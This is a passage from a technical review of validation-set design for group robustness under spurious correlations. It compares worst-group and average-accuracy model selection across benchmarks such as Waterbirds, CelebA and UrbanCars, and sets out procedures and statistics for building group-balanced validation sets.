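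The claim holds less clearly for individual datasets. When both methods were selected using group labels, group DRO beat ERM by 10.4 points on MultiNLI but by only 1.6 on Waterbirds. Without the selection losses for each dataset, we can't tell whether the selection criterion still mattered more than the training method on MultiNLI. Using group labels in training also helps on average, with group DRO 7 points ahead of ERM.

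The 15-point loss is also specific to selecting on average accuracy, which is a poor criterion. Yang and colleagues found a much smaller loss when selecting on worst-class accuracy, which needs no group labels either. Group labels therefore have a smaller advantage over the best label-free criterion than over average accuracy.

The result also depends on which models are trained, because selection can only choose among those. Liu and colleagues also selected ERM on worst-group validation accuracy, but their CelebA model reached only 47.2%, compared with 79.7% for Idrissi and colleagues. Both used a ResNet-50 and, in the winning runs, batches of 128 images. Liu and colleagues tried only three pairs of learning rate and weight decay, which did not include the best setting of Idrissi and colleagues, a learning rate of 0.0001 with a weight decay of 0.1. The nearest pair with the same learning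 rate had a weight decay of 0.01. The wider search by Idrissi and colleagues probably explains much of the difference of more than 30 points, although the two studies did not share code or a training schedule.

### Early stopping

For some methods, the selection criterion matters most when choosing a checkpoint. Idrissi and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy peaked early in training and then declined with class reweighting, group reweighting and group DRO. On Waterbirds, the best group-reweighting models came from epoch 3 of 360 on average, and the best group DRO models from epoch 6. Worst-group accuracy was much more stable with group subsampling, whose best models came from around epoch 175.

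The arithmetic of reweighting suggests why. Suppose each epoch draws 4,795 images, the size of the Waterbirds training set, with a quarter from each group. After three epochs the network has seen each of the 56 waterbirds on land about 64 times. Idrissi and colleagues point out that k random draws from a group of N images produce on average N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^k) different images. For the 3,498 landbirds on land, this is about 64% of the group, so over a third remain unseen. Early in training, then, reweighting behaves much like subsampling. Later, the network has time to memorise the few minority images it keeps seeing, which raises its training accuracy on them but doesn't help with new ones. Some of the models reached 100% worst-group accuracy on the training data, so they must have memorised at least part of the worst group.

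*FairDropout* (2025) offers more direct evidence about memorisation. Its method confines memorisation of individual examples to designated neurons, which the developer can switch off after training. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA levelled off at about 45% with those neurons active, much as it does under ERM, and at about 80% with them switched off.

Average accuracy barely changes when accuracy on minority groups falls, because those groups carry so little weight in it. A developer who watches only the average therefore has little reason to stop training. When Liu and colleagues tuned for average accuracy, they typically ended up with weaker weight decay and more epochs of training.

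But overtraining does not explain the whole loss. In another ablation, Idrissi and colleagues considered only models trained to the end with the weakest weight decay.

| Method | Loss without early stopping or strong weight decay | Loss when selecting on average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| JTT | 9.9 | 19.7 |
| Class reweighting | 6.5 | 13.1 |
| Class subsampling | 8.5 | 24.4 |
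| Group reweighting | 12.0 | 17.2 |
| Group subsampling | 1.5 | 10.4 |
| Group DRO | 10.3 | 14.9 |

Giving up early stopping and strong weight decay lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.3 points on average, half the loss from selecting on average accuracy. Weak regularisation therefore can't explain the whole loss. This is clearest for group subsampling, which hardly needs regularisation but still lost 10.4 points when models were selected on average accuracy. Selecting this way must also have led to poor choices of other settings, such as the learning rate or batch size.

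Selecting on average accuracy can also make a developer stop training too soon. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for a number of epochs while a ResNet-34 was training on Waterbirds, its accuracy on minority validation images kept rising while its accuracy on majority images fell before recovering. The paper interprets this as the network unlearning the shortcut. Average accuracy fell too, so a developer who stopped at the first sustained drop would have kept a model that relied more on the background. A fixed rule such as "stop early" therefore cannot replace measuring minority accuracy.

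### The ablations in *Just Train Twice* and *MaskTune*

Methods that try to find the minority examples without using group labels in training can lose even more worst-group accuracy. Liu and colleagues tested three of these methods, JTT, CVaR DRO and Learning from Failure (LfF), on the image benchmarks. CVaR DRO trains on the fraction of examples that currently has the highest loss. LfF trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to the examples that the biased network finds hard. The table gives each method's worst-group test accuracy after tuning on either average or worst-group validation accuracy.

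| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst-group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst-group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| LfF | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| JTT | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

The losses range from 13.9 to 52.8 percentage points, and five of the six exceed 20. The phrase "over 20%" describes these results better than it describes those of Idrissi and colleagues, even when the losses are measured in percentage points.

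The losses are probably this large partly because these methods have settings that weaken or disable them. JTT, for example, reduces to ERM if the number of repetitions is one. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that when a method has settings that reproduce ERM's behaviour, selecting on average accuracy will tend to favour those settings. The developer then uses a more complicated method but gets roughly the model that standard training would have produced.

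*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that trains an ERM model, covers the parts of each image on which the model relied most, and fine-tunes the model for one epoch on the covered images. On CelebA, without group labels in training or validation, the paper reports worst-group accuracies of 78.0% for MaskTune and 55.0% for DivDis, which trains several classifiers to disagree with one another. It does not report either method's accuracy when selected with group labels, so these results do not show how much worst-group accuracy is lost by selecting without them.

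The other results in the comparison, for CVaR DRO, LfF and JTT, are identical to those of Liu and colleagues, so they are not independent evidence. The table also mismatches them. It lists CVaR DRO selected without group labels at 36.1% worst-group accuracy and 82.5% average accuracy, but Liu and colleagues reported the 82.5% for the model they selected *with* group labels. The LfF and JTT results have the same problem. This makes it look as if selecting on average accuracy produced models that were poor even on average.

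Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues list the ERM baseline as using no validation group labels, with 47.2% worst-group and 95.6% average accuracy. But these figures come from Liu and colleagues, who tuned ERM on worst-group validation accuracy. The comparison with ERM is therefore unfair to the three other methods.

Later papers have relied on this table. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) cites it to show that robust training methods perform much worse when models are selected without group labels. That conclusion is sound, but for these three methods it rests on a single experiment by Liu and colleagues. *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) reprints the table's baselines and remarks that many of the methods do worse than ERM, a claim that depends on the mislabelled baseline.

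### Does the gap persist in later work?

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues provide a genuinely new measurement. They trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, with three seeds per setting and calculated what they call the price of unawareness:

price = (best test worst-group accuracy among all candidates) / (test worst-group accuracy of the candidate with the best average validation accuracy)

A value of 1 means that average accuracy picked the best candidate. Unlike the earlier studies, this one weighted the Waterbirds validation images to match the training proportions, so its selection was in-distribution.

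| Method | Waterbirds, selected on average accuracy | Waterbirds, price | CelebA, selected on average accuracy | CelebA, price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 44.9% | 1.03 | 34.8% | 1.01 |
| LfF | 51.1% | 1.32 | 40.0% | 1.68 |
| JTT | 44.5% | 1.36 | 37.8% | 1.25 |
| MaskTune | 35.7% | 1.53 | 37.0% | 1.07 |

For JTT on Waterbirds, the best candidate's worst-group accuracy was about 60%, which is 1.36 times that of the candidate selected on average accuracy. Selecting on average accuracy therefore lost about 16 points and left JTT no better than ERM. For LfF on CelebA, the loss was about 27 points. Validation group labels could have recovered at most these losses from the same candidates, because the best candidate was identified using the test set.

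ERM's loss in worst-group accuracy is surprisingly small, given that it was 15.6 points in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues. The main reason may be that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already used average validation accuracy to decide when to stop each run. Their candidates differed only in learning rate and weight decay, so they could not compare the chosen epoch with a better one from the same run. If so, much of ERM's loss in the earlier study came from the choice of checkpoint.

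MaskTune's 37.0% on CelebA is also far below the 78.0% in the original paper. The new experiment used a smaller network and only 15% of the training images, so it does not refute the earlier result. However, it shows that the method's success without group labels depends heavily on the setup.

More recent papers mostly assume the gap exists. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects every method's best checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, including methods that need no group labels in training. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) reports that most methods get significantly worse when group labels are missing from both training and validation, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of selection. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations,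 Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, deliberately kept the spurious correlation in their validation data. They warn that average accuracy on such data overestimates how well a model generalises, and that selection becomes unreliable when the data contains very few minority examples.

Selecting on worst-group accuracy does not always give the best worst-group accuracy at test time. In *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025), a set of image benchmarks with adjustable group diversity, one high-diversity setting gave slightly better test worst-group accuracy when models were selected on average accuracy instead. Selecting on the mean accuracy of the three worst groups worked better than selecting on the single worst group.

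The benefit of tuning on worst-group loss also depends on sample size. *ShakyPrepend* (2026), a study of algorithms that learn to predict well on many groups at once, compared tuning on worst-group loss with tuning on total loss over 20 runs. Tuning on worst-group loss improved worst-group performance with 26,000 training points, but with 260 it sometimes produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning on total loss, because the estimate for the worst group was so noisy. The paper recommends tuning on the measure that matters in the application when validation data is plentiful, and on total loss when it is scarce.

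## How does a group-balanced validation set work, and how is one built?

A group-balanced validation set gives each of G groups the same weight, 1/G, however rare that group is in the training data. If two models' accuracies on group g differ by Δa_g, their scores differ by

ΔA_bal = (1/G) Σ Δa_g

The balanced score gives each group equal weight, regardless of its share of the data. In Waterbirds, accuracy on waterbirds on land has a weight of 25% in the balanced score, compared with 1.2% in a score computed on data with the training proportions.

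### What equal weights change

Model A came out about two images ahead of model B on 1,200 in-distribution images. But on 600 majority and 600 minority images, A gets 597 + 360 = 957 right and B gets 588 + 510 = 1,098. Their scores are 79.75% and 91.5%, with standard errors of 1.0 and 0.8 points. B's lead is about nine times the standard error of the difference if the two models' mistakes are unrelated, and usually more if they tend to miss the same images.

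The balanced score estimates accuracy in a deployment where every group is equally common. If minority cases make up 5% of deployment and only the total number of errors matters, model A is still very slightly better. A developer who balances the set has decided that errors on rare cases should count for more than their share of deployment, or that this share may change.

An experiment in *GRIT* (Bai, Currie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the group weights matter when the validation images stay the same. It used UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images in which the classifier must tell urban cars from country cars. The background and a second object beside the car each match the label in 95% of the training images. The combinations of label, background and object form eight groups, and the validation set has 125 images from each. The researchers scored models on this set in two ways,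 by the lowest group accuracy and by a mean that weights the groups by their training frequencies. They compared the two scores for ERM and for two methods that learn from pairs of images in which only the background or the object differs. Prediction consistency penalises a model for giving different outputs within a pair. GRIT removes the directions in which the pairs' features differ before it trains the classifier.

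| Method | Worst-group test accuracy, selected on minimum | Worst-group test accuracy, selected on training-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 20.4% | 15.3% |
| Prediction consistency | 68.3% | 29.9% |
| GRIT | 71.9% | 51.7% |

The difference for ERM is small compared with its standard deviation across seeds, which is 9.5 points under the first criterion. For prediction consistency, selecting on the training-weighted score usually gave the smallest penalty in the search, which nearly disabled the method. For GRIT, it gave checkpoints from epochs 35 to 100, while selecting on the minimum usually gave checkpoints from epochs 1 to 7. Selecting on the minimum also lowered GRIT's test accuracy, weighted by the training frequencies, from 95.5% to 89.3%. Bai and colleagues did not try the group-balanced mean, so the table shows the combined effect of dropping the training weights and taking the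 minimum.

### Sampling equal numbers or weighting the examples

A developer can compute the balanced score from in-distribution data without resampling it. Let p_g = n_g/n be group g's share of the n validation examples, and let c_i be 1 if the model classifies example i correctly and 0 if it does not. Give every example in group g the weight w_g = (1/G)/p_g. The weighted accuracy is then

(1/n) Σ w_g c_i = Σ p_g · (1/G)/p_g · a_g = (1/G) Σ a_g

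where the first sum runs over examples and the other two over groups. The result is the plain mean of the per-group accuracies. With two groups and a minority share of 5%, each minority image has a weight of 10 and each majority image about 0.53, so one minority image counts as much as 19 majority images.

This score equals accuracy in a deployment with equally common groups only if two assumptions hold, which Tsirigotis and colleagues state formally. The first is that examples within a group follow the same distribution in the validation data and in deployment. If the waterbirds on land in the validation set are all gulls on grass, accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on ducks on snow. The second is that every group in deployment also occurs in the validation data. If a group is missing, p_g = 0, so its weight is undefined and there are no examples to apply it to.

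Weighting a rare group more heavily does not make the estimate of its accuracy any more precise. For independent examples, the variance of the balanced score is

Var = (1/G²) Σ a_g(1 − a_g)/n_g

so a group with few examples contributes a large term whatever its weight. The table compares three ways to get a balanced score for models A and B. All three have the same expected scores, 79.75% and 91.5%.

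| Validation data | Majority images | Minority images | Standard error, A | Standard error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 in-distribution images, weighted | 1,140 | 60 | 3.2 points | 2.3 points |
| The same images, with surplus majority images discarded | 60 | 60 | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 1,200 images collected in equal numbers | 600 | 600 | 1.0 points | 0.8 points |

Weighting still separates the models here by about three standard errors, but the developer would need 10,000 to 12,000 in-distribution images to match the precision of the balanced collection. Discarding majority images never improves precision, though it barely reduces it because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the minority. A developer who already has the data should therefore weight it, while one who can still decide what to collect or label should aim for equal numbers from each group.

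If all groups are about equally hard, weighting needs (1/G²) Σ 1/p_g times as many images as equal sampling for the same precision. For the Waterbirds training proportions this factor is 7.3, so 1,199 images drawn in those proportions would give about the same precision as 163 balanced ones. Equal group sizes are not quite optimal. The variance of the mean is lowest when n_g is proportional to √(a_g(1 − a_g)), which gives more images to groups where the models are often wrong. But a developer rarely knows the accuracies a_g beforehand, so equal sizes are a reasonable default.

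Learning theory gives the same dependence on group size. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) builds on a theorem by Tosh and Hsu that covers all the models and groups under comparison at once. With probability 1 − δ, the measured loss on each group differs from the true loss by at most 9√(D/n_g), where D grows with the richness of the sets of models and groups, and n_g is the size of the group, not of the whole validation set. The constant 9 makes the bound too loose to be useful at benchmark sizes. For the 133 waterbirds on land in the official validation split, the bound exceeds 1, which is already the largest possible difference for a loss between 0 and 1.

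Even the group-balanced mean is unreliable when a group has very few examples. Delzer and Bender had only two minority images in their validation set, and they warn that a long search may find a model that gets both right by luck. A model that is right half the time on such images would get both right in one run out of four.

### The procedure

1. Name the suspected spurious attributes, such as the background of a photograph or the hospital that took an X-ray. Crossing them with the labels gives the list of groups, which grows quickly. A second two-valued attribute would turn the four groups of Waterbirds into eight. In UrbanCars, the rarest group for each label has 10 of that label's 4,000 training images. A validation set of 1,000 images with the same proportions would contain about one image from each of those groups.

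2. Label the attributes, and look for the rare groups where they are likely to be. At the Waterbirds training proportions, a developer would have to label about 8,600 random images to find 100 waterbirds on land. If the bird labels already exist, labelling the backgrounds of about 2,000 waterbirds is enough. The rare groups also deserve a check by hand, because errors in the class labels collect there. If 5% of the Waterbirds training labels were wrong, about 175 landbirds on land would be filed as waterbirds on land, alongside 53 real ones.

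3. Draw the same number of examples from each group, or keep them all and weight them. Equal sampling is awkward when groups overlap, as in the 16-group version of CivilComments. The validation counts given by Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, range from 162 toxic comments that mention a religion other than Christianity or Islam to 5,120 non-toxic comments that mention women. In such cases it is simpler to compute each group's accuracy separately and then combine the results.

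4. Keep a separate test set that also has enough examples from each group, and do not use it until the choice is final. Repeated scoring on one fixed set lets the search fit the peculiarities of that set, which Zhang and colleagues compare to the way contestants overfit a public leaderboard. The split should separate the underlying sources as well as the files, so that photographs of the same patient do not end up on both sides. Bai and colleagues report an audit of the cars, backgrounds and objects in UrbanCars, which found that at most six of the 2,000 validation and test images share a component with a training image. If some of the group-labelled data will also help to train the model, the developer should divide it first. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) reserves half of the validation set for selection alone.

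5. Choose the score before the search begins. Different scores can favour different models, and a developer who compares them afterwards can find one that supports almost any preference.

6. Select the checkpoint and the hyperparameters with that same score. Tsirigotis and colleagues do this by scoring the model after every epoch, keeping the best epoch of each run, and then comparing runs. Stopping on average accuracy could discard a run's best checkpoint before that comparison. Idrissi and colleagues found that results depended more on the learning rate than on any other setting, so it makes sense to spend much of the search there.

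The protocol in *GRIT* also guards against lucky seeds. Bai and colleagues train every candidate with three seeds, retrain the best three candidates with two more, and choose the one with the best mean validation score over all five. They then train the chosen configuration with ten new seeds, use the same validation score to select a checkpoint from each run, and only then compute test accuracy.

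### Mean, minimum or something in between

The developer has to combine the per-group accuracies into one number, usually the group-balanced mean or the minimum. These two measures can rank models differently. Model C below is the invented bird classifier from the start, and model D is a second invented one.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 85% |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 75% |
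| Waterbirds on land | 60% | 72% |
| Waterbirds on water | 96% | 88% |
| Group-balanced mean | 83.75% | 80% |
| Minimum | 60% | 72% |

Compared with C, D gains 12 points on the worst group but loses 27 points in total on the other three, so C has the higher mean and D has the higher minimum. The two scores disagree when a model raises the lowest accuracy by less than it loses in total on the other groups. This happens because a point gained on one group offsets a point lost on another in the mean, while changes in the other groups don't affect the minimum until one of them becomes the worst.

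The minimum group accuracy suits a developer who cannot predict which group will dominate deployment, or who must not serve any group badly. The mean is better if the developer expects a roughly even mix of groups. If the developer knows the deployment proportions b_g and cares about total accuracy, the right measure is the weighted sum Σ b_g a_g.

The number of groups matters too. A 12-point gain on one group raises the mean by 3 points when there are four groups, but by only 0.12 points when there are 100, so the mean can saturate again. The minimum avoids that problem, but with many groups it is likely to come from whichever small group scored lowest by chance. Tsirigotis and colleagues, who inferred their groups instead of labelling them, found the minimum more suitable for tasks with few classes. They used it for Waterbirds and CelebA, and the balanced mean for tasks such as recognising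 ten coloured digits.

Two other scores use more than one group without giving them all equal weight. A low percentile, such as the accuracy that 90% of groups exceed, ignores the few most extreme groups. A rank-weighted score sorts the groups from highest loss to lowest and gives later ones less weight. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, borrowed the weights from discounted cumulative gain (DCG), a measure of search-engine quality:

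DCG@k = Σ l_(i) / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to k

where l_(i) is the i-th highest group loss and lower totals are better. The first four weights are 1, 0.63, 0.5 and 0.43. Applied to the error rates of the two bird classifiers, with all four groups included, the formula gives 55.0 for C and 56.4 for D. It agrees with the mean here, but by a narrow margin.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested these scores on three collections of reviews, from Amazon, IMDB and Yelp. The task is to predict a review's star rating from its text, and each group consists of one user's reviews. The training, validation and test sets have no users in common. The validation and test sets each contain about 1,300 users for Amazon and between 520 and 561 for IMDB and Yelp. The candidates were 16 models trained with JTT, one for each combination of four first-stage training lengths and four upweighting factors. For each score,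 the researchers ranked the models on the validation users and compared this ranking with the ranking by worst-group accuracy on the test users.

The first number in each cell is the Euclidean distance between the two rankings (lower is better). The number in brackets measures their agreement, with a maximum of 1, and gives most weight to the top of the list. The group version of DCG uses the worst 10% or 50% of groups. The percentile version uses the groups at each whole percentile from 0 to 10 or 50.

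| Validation score | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum over groups | 27.0 (0.77) | 14.5 (0.92) | 15.3 (0.91) |
| Mean over groups | 27.0 (0.78) | 15.9 (0.88) | 12.9 (0.97) |
| 10th percentile | 23.5 (0.88) | 15.3 (0.93) | 13.6 (0.96) |
| Group DCG, worst 10% | 21.4 (0.86) | 12.6 (0.95) | 14.0 (0.94) |
| Group DCG, worst 50% | 24.0 (0.82) | 15.6 (0.93) | 12.5 (0.97) |
| Percentile DCG, up to 10 | 20.4 (0.86) | 12.6 (0.95) | 13.2 (0.94) |
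| Percentile DCG, up to 50 | 24.0 (0.82) | 15.0 (0.93) | 12.2 (0.97) |

Two random orderings of 16 models would be about 26 apart. On Amazon, then, neither the minimum nor the mean ordered the models better than chance by this measure, even though the minimum was what the researchers wanted to predict. The minimum may have done poorly because it changes more between validation and test sets than the 10th percentile does. A standard model's worst user had an accuracy of 6.3% in validation and 12.0% in the test set, while its 10th percentiles were 54.7% and 53.3%. The minimum also produced many ties. Six of the 16 models had the same worst-group accuracy, and seven had the same 10th percentile. Some ties are unavoidable because a user with 75 reviews allows only 76 possible accuracies, but the rank-weighted scores rarely tied.

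These results favour some smoothing when there are hundreds of groups and the test groups are new. They are less relevant to Waterbirds, where the same four groups appear in validation and test. The evidence is also limited, with one set of 16 models per dataset and no error bars. The best cutoff was 10 on Amazon and IMDB but 50 on Yelp, which a developer would not know in advance. By the bracketed measure, the simple 10th percentile did best on Amazon.

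### How much group-labelled data is enough?

*Just Train Twice* (JTT), by Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, and *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, by Li, Liu and Hu (2023), both reduced the Waterbirds validation set and used its group labels only for tuning. The second paper's method, BAM, resembles JTT but deliberately makes the first model more biased so that its errors identify minority examples better. The third column assumes that each reduced set kept the proportions of the full one.

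| Share of validation set | Images | Waterbirds on land | JTT, worst-group test accuracy | BAM, worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,199 | 133 | 86.7% | 89.8% |
| 1/5 | 240 | 27 | 84.0% | 89.1% |
| 1/10 | 120 | 13 | 86.9% | 88.4% |
| 1/20 | 60 | 7 | 76.0% | 86.2% |

With about 13 waterbirds on land, JTT and BAM both stayed within 1.5 points of their results for the full set. With about seven, JTT lost more than 10 points and BAM lost 3.6. The standard error of an accuracy near 85% is about 10 points with 13 images, so it is surprising that so few suffice. They probably do because the search did not have to find the single best model. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues found that JTT's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was high whenever the first stage lasted between 40 and 60 epochs, and lower when it was shorter or longer. A noisy score is enough to find a range that wide,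 but not to rank the models within it.

On CelebA, JTT reached 81.1% with the full validation set, a fifth of it and a tenth of it, and 82.2% with a twentieth. The three identical results suggest that the same candidate won each time. A twentieth of the set is 993 images, with about nine blond men among them. (The caption of the table in *Just Train Twice* places the drop at a twentieth on CelebA, but the numbers show it on Waterbirds.)

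The number of examples in the rarest group is a safer guide to whether a validation set is large enough than the total number of examples. The Waterbirds figure of 120 images applies to the official validation split, which has balanced backgrounds. A random sample of 120 images with the training proportions would contain only one or two waterbirds on land, and a developer would need about 1,100 images to expect 13 of them. The CelebA validation set has the training proportions, so its 993 images are a fairer guide to the size of an ordinary random sample.

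*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) considers a developer who has group labels for only a fraction of the minority validation examples. To choose a model, it combines average accuracy on the whole validation set with worst-group accuracy on the labelled fraction, giving the second more weight as the fraction grows. Worst-group results improved for every method tested as more labels became available. Choosing models with a partly labelled set can therefore work better than using average accuracy alone.

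Jo and colleagues (2026) also varied the amount and quality of group-labelled data on Waterbirds, but mainly to see how this affected training. Their method weights each training image by how well it matches a reference set of the 599 validation images that show landbirds on water or waterbirds on land. It computes the weights by optimal transport, which finds how to rearrange one distribution into another with the least total movement. A standard training run then uses those weights.

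| Change to the reference set | Worst-group test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (599 images) | 90.9% |
| Reduced to 25% | 91.1% |
| Reduced to 10% (about 60 images) | 89.8% |
| 10% of class labels flipped | 87.9% |
| 20% flipped | 85.7% |
| 30% flipped | 82.5% |

Jo and colleagues computed useful training weights from about 60 images, but they still selected models by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so this does not show that 60 images are enough for selection. In a further variant, they used no group labels. They used the whole validation set as the reference set and selected models by mean accuracy, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%. They note that the balanced backgrounds of the Waterbirds validation set probably helped. This variant changed both the reference set and the selection score, so it does not show the separate effect of either.

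The noise results are also about training weights, but wrong labels could do more harm in a set used for scoring. At a nominal noise rate of 30%, about 60% of the reference images labelled as waterbirds were really landbirds, because landbirds are so much more common. If the full validation set had the same noise rate, about 60% of its waterbird labels would be wrong too. A model that identified every bird correctly would then score only about 40% on the images labelled as waterbirds, while a model that called every bird a waterbird would score 100%.

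## When does a balanced validation set mislead?

A group-balanced validation set measures accuracy only on the groups its developer named, so the score misleads if the model relies on an attribute nobody labelled. It also misleads if the smallest group has too few examples to measure accuracy precisely. Even an exact score can favour the wrong model when false alarms have serious consequences.

### Luck in small groups

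The official Waterbirds validation split has 133 images of waterbirds on land. If a model classifies 85% of these images correctly, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 133), or about 3.1 percentage points. Choosing the highest of many models' scores also biases the chosen score upward, because it favours models that did well on these images by chance.

Suppose 50 candidates all have a true accuracy of 85% on this group and make independent errors. The highest of 50 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so the top candidate would score about 92%, 7 points above its true accuracy. If one candidate instead had a true accuracy of 88%, at least one of the others would usually outscore it by chance.

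In practice the errors are not independent, because every candidate's score comes from the same 133 images. An unusually hard set of images lowers all the scores together, so only images that some candidates get right and others get wrong can affect which one wins. If any two candidates differ in this way on a fraction d of n images, the expected overstatement for 50 equally good candidates is about 2.25 × √(d/2n). At 85% accuracy, independent errors give d = 25.5% and an overstatement of 7 points. If d is 10%, the overstatement is about 4.4 points.

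Taking the minimum over groups underestimates worst-group accuracy on average, because even if all the groups are equally hard, one of them will score lowest by chance. The table assumes four groups of 133 images, a true accuracy of 85% in each, and candidates with independent errors.

| What the developer reports | Expected score | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate, one group | 85.0% | 0 |
| One candidate, minimum of four groups | 81.8% | −3.2 |
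| Best of 50 candidates, one group | 92.0% | +7.0 |
| Best of 50 candidates, minimum of four groups | 86.3% | +1.3 |

The two biases nearly cancel here, but a developer can't rely on that. If one group is clearly harder than the rest, the minimum nearly always comes from that group, so the downward bias disappears and the upward bias remains.

The downward bias can also change how models rank. Suppose model E has a true accuracy of 85% in all four groups, while model F has 83% in one group and 97% in the others. E has the higher true worst-group accuracy, but its expected measured minimum is 81.8%, compared with about 83% for F.

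Drug discovery provides a quantified example of selection by luck. Klamt, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in PROTAC Activity Prediction*, trained models to predict whether a molecule will cause a cell to destroy a given protein. They tested the models on proteins absent from the training data and averaged the results over 65 such proteins, weighting each equally. Their measure was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one (0.5 for guessing).

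The best of 2,000 hyperparameter trials scored 0.764 with a single seed, but the same configuration averaged only 0.603 over five seeds. The nine configurations ranked below it all averaged higher, between 0.659 and 0.679.

Klamt and colleagues note that this fall of 0.161 is close to the 0.167 predicted by √(2 ln N) σ, an approximation for how far the best of N independent scores exceeds the mean. However, for 2,000 normal draws the approximation uses a multiplier of 3.9, while the exact value is about 3.4, so the prediction should be nearer 0.15. A prediction of 0.167 also implies a σ of about 0.043, but the reported spread over the five seeds was 0.012. Luck with the seed may therefore not explain the whole fall.

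### Two minority images

Delzer and Bender deliberately used far smaller groups. For four of their five datasets, they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only two validation images in each minority group. In the versions with two minority groups, one minority image could change the group-balanced mean by 12.5 points. If 50 models were each right half the time on minority images and made independent errors, there would be a 96% chance that at least one model classified all four minority images correctly.

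P-ClArC, one of the methods tested, estimates which direction in a network's internal representation encodes the spurious attribute and then removes it. The developer has to choose the layer where this is done. On one version of CelebA, the validation score was highest at layer 1 but the test score was highest at layer 6, so choosing the layer by validation score gave a worse model. Validation scores were a better guide on Squares, a set of simple synthetic images in which the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background. There, the validation and test scores of the 20 best candidates for another method followed the same general trend.

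Larger groups did not completely remove the problem. On Follicles, a medical dataset whose minority groups had more than two validation images, the selected P-ClArC model had a group-balanced test accuracy of 76.6%. Another candidate, which differed only in how it estimated the direction, reached 81.1%.

The length of the search also mattered. Group DRO gave steadier results than the more complicated methods. Delzer and Bender think this was probably because it had fewer settings to tune, which made it less likely that the selected model had scored well by chance.

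### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Benefit | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| More minority examples | Better choice and more accurate score | Four times as many examples to halve the standard error |
| Repeated seeds | Fewer winners that owe their place to one lucky run | More training |
| Confidence intervals | Shows which candidates the data cannot separate | Little computation, but often no clear winner |
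| Fresh test set | Removes the selection bias from the reported score | Minority examples that could have gone into validation |

A developer would need 399 more waterbirds on land to halve the standard error for that group. At the training proportions, finding that many would require labelling the backgrounds of about 8,000 waterbirds.

Repeating seeds takes less compute if the developer retrains only the leading candidates. Retraining ten configurations with five seeds each takes 50 runs, or 2.5% of a search with 2,000 trials of equal length. However, extra seeds do not reduce the sampling error from the validation set, because the developer scores every run on the same images.

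A developer comparing two candidates should compute a confidence interval for the difference between their scores on the same images. If exactly one candidate is correct on 10% of 133 images, the standard error of that difference is about 2.7 points, so a lead of less than about 5.4 points could easily be chance. The threshold should be higher after a long search. When the lead is below the threshold, the developer can choose between the candidates on other grounds, such as cost.

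A fresh test set doesn't improve the choice of model, and the lowest group accuracy on it still tends to underestimate the model's true worst-group accuracy. One way to avoid this is to identify the worst group on the validation set and report that group's test accuracy.

### Shortcuts nobody named

A validation set balanced on one attribute can hide a model's reliance on another. In the UrbanCars training images, the background and a second object each match the car's label 95% of the time. Suppose a developer knows only about the background and builds a validation set with equal numbers of images for each combination of label and background, leaving the second object in its training proportions. A classifier that used only the second object would score 95% in all four groups, so its mean and worst-group accuracy would both be 95%. If the developer also split the same images by second object,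 making eight groups, the classifier would score 0% in the four where that object doesn't match the label.

Labelling every conceivable attribute brings back the problem of small groups. Five two-valued attributes and two labels give 64 groups, which would require 8,512 images at 133 per group. If all 64 groups had a true accuracy of 85%, the lowest measured group accuracy would on average be about 7 points below the true value.

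Delzer and Bender found unnamed attributes by accident while trying to recover ones they already knew about. They used Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which makes a heat map of the regions that influenced each prediction and groups similar maps. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for detecting cancer, the known attribute was a colour cast that differed between two hospitals, but SpRAy separated out images with a black bar across part of the picture. In their sample, the bar occurred in only one class. In their CelebA hair-colour data, SpRAy often grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender.

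These results suggest that even a much-studied dataset can contain shortcuts that its listed groups do not cover. The researchers had no labels for the new attributes, so they could not measure accuracy on the corresponding groups or tell how much the shortcuts reduce it.

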